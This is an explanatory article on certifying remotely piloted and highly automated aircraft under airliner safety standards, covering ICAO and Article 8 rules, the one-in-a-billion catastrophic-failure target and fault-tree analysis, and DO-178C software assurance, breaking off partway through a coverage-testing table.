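# Certifying remotely piloted and highly automated aircraft under airliner safety standards

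## What an airliner must be approved for, and what changes when the pilot leaves the cockpit

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government checks that an aircraft is safe enough to carry people and to fly over them. For airliners, separate approvals cover the design, the factory, the individual aeroplane, the airline and the crew. The people who wrote these rules assumed a pilot in the cockpit. Armed forces now routinely fly large aircraft with nobody aboard, and civil operators send smaller ones over farmland, pipelines and open sea, but no airliner may fly uncrewed.

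The legal basis for approving airliners is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), a treaty better known as the Chicago Convention. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO writes minimum standards and publishes them as annexes to the treaty, but it certifies nothing itself. National authorities turn the standards into law, enforce them and issue approvals. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. In the European Union, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs, while the member states' own authorities oversee most airlines, individual aircraft and licences.

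### The approvals behind a commercial flight

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, the regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules that apply to it. For a large aeroplane, those rules are Part 25 of the US aviation regulations or CS-25, EASA's closely matching code. Both cover structure, handling, systems, fire protection and evacuation, and both assume a pilots' compartment, including the view from its windows. The regulator and manufacturer settle a certification basis for each design, which consists of the rules it must meet and special conditions for any feature those rules do not cover. SKYbrary's *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* explains that the certification procedure is set out separately, in rules that Europe and the United States both call Part 21.

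Certifying a new type can take between five and nine years. The FAA reviews the design and the manufacturer's proposed methods of showing compliance, runs ground and flight tests, judges whether airlines can maintain and operate the aeroplane, and works with foreign authorities on import approval. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, as an amendment to an older 737 certificate, in January 2012 and finished in March 2017. The FAA has just over 1,300 certification staff, so it delegates part of the checking to qualified people at the manufacturers and supervises them.

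A type certificate covers a design and the prototypes that proved it. To build copies, the manufacturer needs a production approval. The FAA's *Production Certificates* describes an audit of the factory's organisation, quality system and design data. A company that passes can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aeroplane without having to show anything more. A company without production approval may build under the type certificate alone for six months, and the FAA then has to inspect every aeroplane itself.

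A certificate of airworthiness confirms that an individual aeroplane matches the approved design and is fit for safe flight. Article 31 of the Chicago Convention requires one for every aircraft on an international flight.

An airline needs its own operating certificate to sell seats, even on a fully certificated aeroplane. In the United States, Part 121 sets the rules for scheduled airlines on crew numbers, training, dispatch, maintenance and rest. The European equivalent is the Air Operations regulation, 965/2012. Each pilot must also hold a licence. Under Article 33 of the Convention, other states must recognise airworthiness certificates and crew licences from the state of registry if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an airliner can land in a foreign country without being examined again.

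### Autopilots, remote pilots and autonomous aircraft

An ordinary autopilot can hold a height or heading, follow a programmed route and, on suitably equipped runways, land the aeroplane. The crew chooses what it should do, monitors it, and takes over when it fails or no longer suits the situation. In a highly automated aircraft with a pilot aboard, the systems carry out most or all of the flight while the pilot supervises, but the aircraft is still legally one with a pilot.

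An optionally piloted aircraft has a working cockpit and can also fly with the cockpit empty. Kaman's K-MAX cargo helicopter, which the US Marines used without a crew in Afghanistan, is an example. Such an aircraft counts as conventional when a pilot is in the seat.

A remotely piloted aircraft has a licensed pilot who is not on board. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* distinguishes this from an autonomous aircraft, which it defines as an unmanned aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The classification does not depend on how sophisticated the aircraft's automation is. The manual excludes autonomous aircraft from its scope, along with unmanned free balloons, because nobody can manage either of them in real time.

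SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025) reserves "autonomous" for an entity with both the ability and the authority to choose a new course of action by itself. A drone that follows a stored route with its radio off would be autonomous under ICAO's definition but probably not under SKYbrary's. ICAO also has an intermediate category, the autonomous operation, in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies for a while without pilot intervention. A working paper for ICAO's drone panel (ICAO, 2017) notes that ICAO's manual defines both terms but not "automation".

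In September 2009 ICAO's study group concluded that only remotely piloted aircraft could share ordinary airspace and airports with crewed ones, so it narrowed its work on international rules to them.

### How a large military drone flies

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's armed surveillance drone, weighs nearly five tonnes at take-off. Before a flight, the crew loads a route into the on-board computer, with instructions for what the aircraft should do if it loses contact. In the classic arrangement, a pilot in a ground station near the runway handles the take-off over a direct radio link, then hands control to a pilot in another station, often on another continent, who sends commands by satellite. ICAO's manual allows the same arrangement in civil use, provided only one station controls the aircraft at a time. It distinguishes direct radio from satellite links mainly by whether the path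 adds appreciable or variable delay.

To make the aircraft climb, the pilot enters a new altitude at the station, which sends it to the aircraft as a digital message over the control link. The flight computer then adjusts the control surfaces and throttle, using onboard sensors to make corrections many times a second. The aircraft sends back its height, speed, engine readings and a camera picture, and the pilot watches the climb on a screen.

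The on-board computer, rather than the pilot on the ground, therefore balances the aircraft from second to second. If the link drops, the computer keeps flying and follows its stored instructions. The crew of an airliner on autopilot likewise enters an altitude and a computer flies to it, so the step from one to the other looks small. But the airliner also has two people aboard who can look out of the window, smell smoke, reach a circuit breaker and deal with a failure that nobody wrote a procedure for.

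### What the approvals must now cover

When the pilot leaves the cockpit, certification has to cover more than the aircraft. Under the new position that ICAO (2025) set out in training slides for a workshop in Nairobi, the type certificate of a remotely piloted aircraft must include the remote pilot station and the control link, and the certificate of airworthiness must cover the whole system. The aircraft's records must therefore describe equipment that may be in another country. If an outside company, such as a satellite provider, supplies the link, the operator needs a service agreement with it, and the operator's state must approve that agreement.

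The operator and the pilot also need new documents. In April 2024 ICAO adopted a certificate for operators of remotely piloted aircraft, modelled on the one airlines hold. ICAO's lawyers read the Convention's article on crew licences as covering only people who work on board, so a separate standard in the annex on rules of the air requires remote pilots to hold a licence. Countries' duty to recognise foreign licences may not extend to remote pilots.

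ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft do not yet cover passenger flights. Its manual left carrying people out of the initial framework. The airworthiness standards followed in 2021. In Uniting Aviation's *ICAO Council makes progress on new remotely piloted aircraft system standards*, the president of ICAO's Council described them as a baseline for international cargo and aerial work, with passenger aircraft to come later. The 2024 operating rules include a chapter for cabin crew, but ICAO has marked it as reserved for future use.

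The international standards for remotely piloted aircraft are incomplete even for cargo flights. ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel*, which is drafting them, has to bring these aircraft into shared airspace while keeping the existing level of safety for crewed aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration* (2026), provisions for pilot licences, airworthiness, operators and safety management were in place after the panel's March 2026 meeting. Provisions for the control link, air traffic management, airports, and detect and avoid (the equipment and procedures that replace the on-board pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft) were still being developed. The unfinished provisions depend on one another. For example, according to *B.3.1.8 RPASP*, a report from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers,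 the group finishing the detect-and-avoid guidance also has to work out how well the control link must perform to support it.

Sources disagree on the date of the standards. Eugenio Diotalevi, the controllers' representative on the panel, reported in 2024 that ICAO had decided to postpone them from November 2026 to November 2028, citing unclear points about the link and detect and avoid, though he said he had only partial information. ICAO's slides of June 2025 still give 2026 for airworthiness, operations and the link, with 26 November as the day for type certification. The 2026 date is more likely because the slides are later and first-hand.

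### State aircraft, civil aircraft and Article 8

Military drones have been exempt from nearly all of this because the Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes aircraft in military, customs and police service as state aircraft. When governments write rules for these, they promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. A defence ministry can set its own design standard, approve its own drone and fly it at home, commonly in segregated airspace, which is reserved for one user to keep other traffic out. The military certificate has no direct effect in civil law, and the ministry may not send the drone over another country without that country's agreement.

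Article 8 bars civil aircraft without a pilot from flying over another state's territory unless that state gives special authorization. It also requires every state to ensure that pilotless flights in airspace open to civil traffic are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

The clause predates the treaty and comes from a 1929 protocol amending the Paris Convention of 1919. Both remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft had already flown in the First World War. ICAO concludes from this history that "without a pilot" means without a pilot on board, so Article 8 still applies to a flight with a remote pilot, even one who is well qualified and firmly in control.

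A state has practical reasons to want a say. The Convention lets it order an intruding civil aircraft to land, and ICAO expects a remote pilot to be able to comply, even when the instruction is visual. A crew on board can see an interceptor's signals through the window, but a remote pilot sees them only if the aircraft's equipment picks them up and the link transmits them.

An operator applies for permission to each state on the route, normally at least seven days before the flight, and encloses copies of its certificates and licences. States may agree on a simpler procedure between themselves. But this permission is required in addition to the ordinary mutual recognition of certificates, so any country on the route could still refuse a pilotless airliner whose certificates are all in order.

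The restriction applies to the flight, so an optionally piloted aircraft does not need this permission while a pilot is aboard. Flights inside the state of registry remain under the national authority, which makes domestic cargo the natural place to start. In August 2026 the FAA, the state of Louisiana and the manufacturer Elroy Air completed a demonstration with a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft, according to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026).

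The scope of Article 8 is still unsettled. A paper for the 37th session of ICAO's Legal Committee raised the question of whether the article applies only to aircraft in international navigation, and called for guidelines. At its 40th session, in October 2026, the committee confirmed that ICAO needs to keep working on how the Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board (ATC News, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*, 2026).

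### The argument against a simple transfer

A drone's control loop is very similar to that of an airliner on autopilot. The argument that a manufacturer still cannot install the drone's loop in an airliner has four premises.

1. Airliner rules demand that catastrophic failures be extremely rare, on the order of one in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure.
2. Armed forces and their suppliers built existing drone systems to other targets.
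3. Taking the pilot off the aircraft moves safety duties, such as avoiding traffic and coping with unforeseen failures, onto equipment.
4. The accepted standards for that equipment are incomplete.

If all four hold, a working drone system cannot simply go into an airliner, because nobody has shown that it meets the airliner target and there is no agreed way to show it.

The further conclusion that only governments can supply what is missing needs some extra support, because private effort does much of the drafting. Participants at a 2007 ICAO meeting found that RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies in which industry and regulators write technical standards together, already had the drone specifications well under way. But such a standard counts only once a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance, a method of showing that a rule is met. And no company can grant itself a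 type certificate or an Article 8 permission.

Some of the premises are weaker than others. The claim about military targets applies to existing drones, but would not apply to one designed to airliner targets from the start. The claim about missing standards becomes weaker with each annex ICAO completes. Missing standards also don't rule out approval, since a regulator can write special conditions for a single design, though that too is a government's decision. Equipment may come to perform some of the pilot's duties better than people do, but the argument still holds as long as someone has to prove this to the regulator.

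## How rare a catastrophic failure must be

The argument against moving a drone's controls straight into an airliner starts with how rare catastrophic failures must be under airliner rules. The requirement is in section 25.1309 of Part 25 and the section of the same number in CS-25. It applies to nearly every system on a large aeroplane, including coffee makers. Other sections cover structural strength and the aeroplane's natural handling, but 25.1309 also applies to systems that the handling rules rely on, such as stall warnings.

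### Five classes of failure

Engineers applying the section work with failure conditions, which are states that one or more failures or errors put the aeroplane in, such as the loss of every cockpit display. Many different faults can lead to the same failure condition. In its guidance on the section, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effect and sets a permitted frequency for all but the mildest class.

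| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
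| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The regulation uses only the verbal terms. The figures come from the guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method if the FAA accepts it. A condition is "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of the type. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, and normally also if it would prevent the aeroplane from flying on and landing safely. These definitions assume people on board, so aircraft that carry nobody need their own targets.

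For the two most serious classes, the FAA can accept a result up to three times the stated figure, because data on component failures are rarely precise. But if a failure matters only during landing, the design must meet the limit for each landing, and the manufacturer cannot spread the risk over the hours of cruise.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Early aviation engineers checked that an aeroplane could survive any single fault, but did not calculate probabilities. Designers then kept adding functions whose failure could destroy the aeroplane. In September 1982 the FAA began assigning numerical probabilities to the terms in the rule, so that these additions would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

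The figure for catastrophic conditions started from the accident record of the time, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aeroplane's systems, or one per 10 million hours, and regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse. But nobody can check a total like that until engineers have analysed every system on the aeroplane, so the regulators divided it up in advance. They assumed that a large aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

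10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness also describes this division by 100. It says EASA plans to apply the resulting figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

The figure of 100 conditions is a convenient assumption rather than a count, and the expected number of accidents depends on it. For example, a fleet of 5,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 300 million hours. A single condition at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average in the life of that fleet, which just about fits "not expected to occur". If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have 30 accidents on average. The target therefore works only if most conditions stay well below the limit.

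Remote control and high automation would make the list of catastrophic conditions longer. An airliner that avoids traffic by itself, or lands by itself when its control link fails, can fail in new ways that kill everyone aboard. If the list grew from 100 conditions to 150, the same limit for each condition would allow 50% more accidents. A regulator that kept to the 1982 aim would have to tighten the limit or show that the new equipment removes at least as much risk as it adds. The equipment might well remove more, since it could prevent some of the nine tenths of accidents that did not come from system failures, which the calculation leaves out.

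### No single failure may be catastrophic

Section 25.1309 also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, however unlikely. The manufacturer has to assume that any one component or connection will fail during any flight, and show that the aeroplane survives. A part whose failure would be catastrophic needs a backup even if its calculated failure rate is one in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception only for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree will not happen, and it does not accept probability calculations as evidence of that.

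In fail-safe design, no single failure causes a catastrophe, and no combination of failures does so unless that combination is extremely improbable. Designers achieve this by duplicating systems, separating them physically, warning the crew of faults, making parts easy to check and limiting the damage from a failure. The FAA advises that one of these techniques alone is seldom enough.

The FAA defines a single failure as "any failure or set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent". Three computers that stop together because of one leak count as a single failure, and the manufacturer has to prove that a leak would not stop all three. When the FAA was revising the section, the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier asked it to restrict the term to a single occurrence affecting one component. The FAA refused in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), because it wants manufacturers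 to treat a common-cause failure, one event that disables several supposedly independent channels at once, as a single failure.

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the aeroplane's hydraulic systems. Each could have powered the controls without the other two, but their pipes ran close together in the tail. Separate rules now cover engine bursts, and section 25.1309 requires manufacturers to look for many other shared causes of failure. The FAA's examples include spilled fluid, a small fire, the loss of cooling, excessive voltage, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. The assessment leaves out sabotage, so protecting a control link from deliberate interference needs a separate security case.

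### Hazard assessment, fault trees and tests

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aeroplane and each of its systems must do, then work out what would happen if each function stopped or worked wrongly in each phase of flight. Losing the ability to raise or lower the nose is catastrophic, for example, while losing one of several ways of doing so may be only major. This severity class sets the permitted probability and the depth of the analysis, so choosing too mild a class makes every later step too lenient.

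For each hazardous or catastrophic condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and trace downwards through the failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of two failures if either would be enough, and multiply them if both have to occur. They also work upwards from individual parts, listing how each one can fail and what would follow. This can turn up faults missing from the tree, while the tree draws attention to obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to detect it.

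Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers check this with common-cause analysis, which includes tracing shared power supplies, sensors and cooling, and identifying parts that sit close together in the airframe. They then confirm the assumed effects of failures on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. For example, a test pilot may switch off a channel to see whether the aeroplane stays as controllable as the analysis assumes. This test checks the effect of the failure but gives almost no information about how often it will occur.

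The FAA treats software differently because programming mistakes are present from the start and do not arise from wear at a measurable rate. It classes them as errors rather than failures and relies on a strict development process, with requirements that increase with the severity of the possible effects.

Simple, conventional systems can sometimes meet the standard through engineering judgement and a good service record, without a calculated probability of failure. For a complex system, the manufacturer has to show that it closely resembles an earlier system in design, installation and use, and that the earlier system complied.

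### Three channels, worked through

Suppose a hypothetical airliner has three flight-control computers, or channels, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per flight hour. The aeroplane follows commands that at least two channels agree on, so it loses control if two fail.

There are three possible pairs. The chance that a particular pair fails in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, so the chance that any of the three pairs fails is about 3 in 100 million. That is more than 3,000 times lower than the chance that a single computer fails, but still 30 times the limit.

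A better design could have each computer detect its own faults and switch itself off, so that the aeroplane can fly on the last one. All three would then have to fail, and the chance of that would be 1 in a trillion, well within the limit.

If 1% of failures are common to all three channels, all three will fail together at a rate of 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million, per hour. That is a thousand times the limit.

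| Arrangement | Chance of losing control per hour | Against the limit of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times over |
| Three independent computers, two needed | 3 in 100 million | 30 times over |
| Three independent computers, one needed | 1 in a trillion | 1,000 times under |
| Three computers, 1% of failures common | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times over |

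The last row hardly changes if only one working computer is needed, or if the manufacturer adds a fourth, because a shared failure disables every computer. With computers this reliable, no more than one failure in 100,000 could be shared if the aircraft is to meet the standard. No company could prove that by counting failures, because it would have to record some 300,000 without a shared one, which would take about a billion flight hours.

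Engineers therefore try to remove the causes of shared failures. They place the channels in different parts of the aeroplane, feed them from separate power supplies and build them from different components. Boeing, for example, put three different types of processor in each of the 777's primary flight computers.

### Why three copies of a drone's computer are not fail-safe

Three copies of a drone's flight computer would run the same program on the same type of processor, so an unusual combination of inputs that crashes one copy will probably crash all three at the same moment. Close to 100% of faults of this kind are shared by all the copies, so three computers are barely safer against them than one. Under the FAA's definition, a simultaneous crash of all three computers is a single failure, so the design breaks the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

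The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way in June 1996. It carried two identical units to measure its motion, one as a backup. A number became too large for the space the software reserved for it, and both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path, which produced larger values.

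A drone computer's flight record would also be weak evidence for an airliner, because the vehicle is different. The manufacturer could rely on that record only by showing that the new installation and use closely resembled the old ones and that the original met the airliner rule. That is difficult if the drone's makers designed it to another standard.

Extra computers also don't protect against failures elsewhere in the aircraft, such as the loss of the MQ-9's only engine. Three copies of a computer might share an airspeed sensor, a cooling fan or the device that compares their outputs, and each of those would need the same examination. A manufacturer could make the arrangement fail-safe by adding a computer of a different design and separating power, sensors and wiring, but that would mean redesigning much of the control system.

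### Can anyone measure one in a billion?

Critics object that such small probabilities are calculated rather than measured. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight), a company would have to fly about three billion hours without seeing it. Engineers instead multiply larger probabilities together, and the result can be badly off if their assumptions are wrong.

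Failures of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery support the critics' view. Boeing had estimated that the battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of events by then would have been about 0.01.

The FAA generally considers numbers alone insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable, and it regards meeting the numerical targets as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. It also drops the calculation where it would mean little. In 2024 it excluded jammed flight controls from the probability requirements because calculating numerical probabilities for them is not practical. It also excludes much of the evacuation equipment, and requires particular design features or reliability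 tests instead.

The reply to the critics is that service experience does test the parts of the calculation. Airlines see enough failed pumps, locks and sensors to measure their failure rates, and can check whether the backups worked. One example is the thrust reverser, which turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aeroplane after landing. If one opens in flight it can be fatal, as it was for a Lauda Air 767 over Thailand in 1991. The old rule required the aeroplane to stay controllable if a reverser opened in flight. For years the FAA had also accepted designs whose makers showed that such an opening was extremely improbable, and the 2024 revision made this an official option.

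A consulting firm, Air Tech Consulting, objected, citing three in-flight reverser deployments during the previous year. The FAA examined the reports and found that no reverser had deployed. Some were false warnings. In the others, the primary lock had failed and the door had moved slightly before the secondary lock caught it. These lock failures fit the pattern expected of two independent barriers, where single failures are common enough to count but the backup holds.

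In June 2023 a reverser on a FedEx MD-11 opened in flight. The FAA had not certified that design under the reliability option, although Boeing had relied on a reliability argument for part of the aeroplane's range of speeds and heights. So the reply has its limits even for a familiar mechanism. The broader record is encouraging, since fatal accidents have become much rarer than one per million hours while airliners have added more critical electronics, but better training and warning equipment also contributed.

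Calculated failure probabilities are most trustworthy for familiar parts with physically separate backups and least trustworthy for new technology, such as the 787's battery. Much of the equipment that would replace an on-board pilot is new, which weakens confidence in a calculated one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for a remotely piloted airliner. This doesn't help a manufacturer that wants to skip the calculation, because the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would still apply, and it doesn't depend on probabilities.

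### What the FAA changed in 2024

The revised rules took effect on 26 September 2024. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) links them to four recommendations that the US National Transportation Safety Board made after three accident investigations. The recommendations concerned unreliable or jammed rudders, worn parts, and untested assumptions about new technology, the last following the 787 battery fires. In the accompanying guidance, the FAA also asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law passed after the two 737 MAX crashes.

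The most important change concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. Under the old rules, a design could meet the one-in-a-billion average even if a backup had a 1 in 10 chance of having already failed, as long as the main part failed only once in 100 million hours. Some aeroplanes would then fly for long periods with a failed backup, when one more failure would be catastrophic.

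Manufacturers must now eliminate serious latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep short the time for which they can go unnoticed. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three things:

1. Adding further protection is impractical.
2. Once a hidden failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.
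3. The hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

For example, a standby computer that fails silently at 1 in 10,000 per hour would need a check about every 10 hours to stay within 1 in 1,000. A design that only just met the second and third limits would have a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the allowed rate, so a design has to do better than at least one of those limits.

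This would matter for a remotely piloted airliner. An automatic landing system that takes over when the pilot loses the control link would sit idle on nearly every flight. Without frequent self-tests, a failure in that system would go unnoticed until the link was lost and the aircraft needed it.

The revision also applies the same safety criteria to engine installations, flight controls and other systems, because modern aircraft connect systems that used to be separate, and separate rules could leave a hazard that neither rule covers. It puts the ban on catastrophic single failures in the text of section 25.1309. Inspections that a safety assessment depends on become mandatory limits in the maintenance instructions. Where a computer reduces the loads on the structure, designers must allow for its failure when they calculate the structure's strength.

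In 2006 the FAA asked an advisory group to draft consistent criteria, and the group reported in 2010. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020, but the FAA did not do so until 2024. The two sets of rules now largely agree, so a manufacturer seeking approval from both agencies has less work to repeat.

### The 2026 proposal and automation

On 26 June 2026 the FAA published a further proposal for Part 25, *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization*. Besides writing special conditions, the FAA can exempt a design from a rule or make an equivalent-level-of-safety finding, which accepts a departure from a rule as equally safe. The FAA wants to write the most common of these into the regulations to save manufacturers time and money. It also aims to match more European requirements, which could help manufacturers such as Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and Bombardier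 (Shepardson 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*).

Most of the changes concern the cabin. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists emergency exits and their lighting, lavatory fire protection, stretchers, oxygen outlets and executive jet interiors. In *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), the National Air Transportation Association, a US trade body, points its members to the new provisions for private and low-occupancy aeroplanes. Outside the cabin, the proposal covers flight without normal electrical power and would require a means of stopping crews from moving propeller or reverse-thrust levers into unsafe positions in flight.

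None of these summaries mentions a change to section 25.1309 or any rule on automated flight, remote pilots or control links. The proposal would make conventional airliners easier to certify but would not lower the barriers to uncrewed ones. The FAA (2026) extended the comment period, which closed on 24 September. A week later, Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* that the agency had announced no date for a final rule.

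Regulators still handle automation through special conditions, one design at a time. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has developed a system for its E195-E2 that raises the nose at take-off and controls pitch and bank during the initial climb, while the pilots keep the aeroplane straight on the runway. *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the FAA's explanation that current regulations do not account for a rotation "performed by an automatic system, not a human being". They account for differences in technique between pilots, whereas the new conditions would require tests of the effect of sensor errors and system tolerances. The system would also not be allowed to lengthen the take-off distance by more than 1% with both engines running.

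Embraer applied in December 2021, and the FAA published the proposed conditions nearly five years later, on 27 October 2026. The conditions would set the standard for the system but would not approve it for use. The system covers only one manoeuvre, which lasts a few seconds, and two pilots are on board to take over.

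## How flight software earns approval

The fault trees behind a one-in-a-billion claim include failure rates for pumps, sensors and computers, but not for software errors. Nobody knows how to measure how often these occur well enough for an airliner, so regulators approve software by examining how its makers developed it. Drone software may have flown for years without trouble and still lack the records regulators need.

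### Why testing cannot supply a failure rate

A programming mistake causes a failure only when the software receives the inputs that expose it, so failures seem to arrive at random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used this apparent randomness to calculate how much testing would show that a program is reliable enough for an aircraft.

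A program at the limit of one failure per billion hours would run on one machine for an average of about 114,000 years before failing. Even a billion hours without a failure would leave doubt, because a program exactly at the limit has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting that long. Showing with 95% confidence that a program meets the limit takes about three billion hours without a failure. A company could collect a billion hours in a little over eleven years by running 10,000 copies at once, but it would have to start again after every correction.

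One proposed shortcut is to fix each mistake as it appears and project the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on fewer than 0.1% after six. The projected trend reached their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd mistake would have taken about 340,000 years.

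Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs would make a very reliable system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that several versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Independence is harder to check in better programs because they fail less often. Suppose that two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. The pair would fail a thousand times more often than independence implies, yet it could run for a century without a shared failure.

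Separate versions of the software probably still help against shared faults, but nobody can quantify how much. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli saw a choice between lowering the reliability target and giving up on measurement. Aviation regulators kept the target for the aircraft's systems and gave up on measuring the software's reliability.

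### Setting the level, from the aircraft down

Approval of flight software starts with the whole aircraft. ARP4754B, a guideline from the engineering body SAE International, covers how a manufacturer turns an aircraft's functions into system requirements, checks that the requirements are right, and checks that the equipment meets them. Its companion, ARP4761A, covers the hazard lists, fault trees and common-cause analysis that make up the safety assessment. SAE issued both current editions in December 2023.

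The hazard assessment determines each piece of software's design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously its makers must develop and check it. DO-178C, the software standard from RTCA and EUROCAE, specifies how many objectives software at each level must meet. The totals below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | Main additions |
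|---|---|---|---|
| E | None | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | Reviewed requirements, tests against them, version control |
| C | Major | 62 | Detailed design, checks on the source code, tests that run every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Tests of both outcomes of every decision, more independent checking |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Tests of every condition within a decision, still more independent checking |

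The biggest step is from level D to level C, where developers have to document and check the design inside the program as well as its outward behaviour. The failure rates that vendors often print beside the levels apply to the aircraft's systems, not to the software, and nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

A manufacturer can sometimes develop systems to a lower assurance level if they are independent. If two independent systems would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754B accepts level B for both. The standard gives credit for separate development without quantifying the benefit, so it relies on the kind of judgement that Butler and Finelli showed nobody could confirm by experiment.

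Much of an aircraft's logic now sits in custom chips. Engineers write that logic in a language much like a programming language, and a chip can have too many internal states to test them all. DO-254, which RTCA issued in 2000, therefore applies the same five levels to complex electronics, with similar rules for requirements, tracing and independent checks. A part simple enough to test completely needs much less of this work.

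The FAA certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers, not individual programs or chips, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems that looked sound on their own. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the agency lets manufacturers carry over some evidence for reusable software, such as an operating system, between projects. Even if a drone's autopilot came with good evidence, an airliner's manufacturer would still have to show that it works safely in that airliner.

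### From requirements to code and tests

RTCA published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982 and rewrote it completely in 1992. The current edition dates from 2011, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) accepts it as a means of compliance. Developers may choose their own methods as long as they meet the standard's objectives.

One example is the software for ground spoilers, the panels on an airliner's wing that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and put the aeroplane's weight on its wheels. If they opened in flight, the result could be catastrophic, so we assume here that their software is level A. The work would go roughly as follows.

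1. The developers write plans for the project and agree them with the regulator.
2. They turn the system requirement (the spoilers must open on landing and never in flight) into a precise software requirement. The program opens the spoilers if the crew has armed them and either both main wheels carry weight or the wheels are turning fast.
3. They break this down into detailed requirements that fix the sensors, the thresholds and the timing, until a programmer has no design decisions left to make.
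4. Programmers write the code.
5. Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and run them on the aircraft's type of computer.
6. Throughout, the team records every version, review, test result and known problem.

The records must link each requirement down to the code and tests that fulfil it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. The downward links show whether any code or tests are missing, and the upward links show whether the code does anything that nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

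At the higher levels, many checks require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. At levels A and B, for example, the programmer who wrote a piece of code cannot also confirm that it matches the detailed requirements.

### Coverage testing on one decision

Testers also have to show how much of the code their tests have exercised. The spoiler decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough to cover it at level A:

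| Test | Crew has armed spoilers | Weight on both main wheels | Wheels turning fast | Spoilers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
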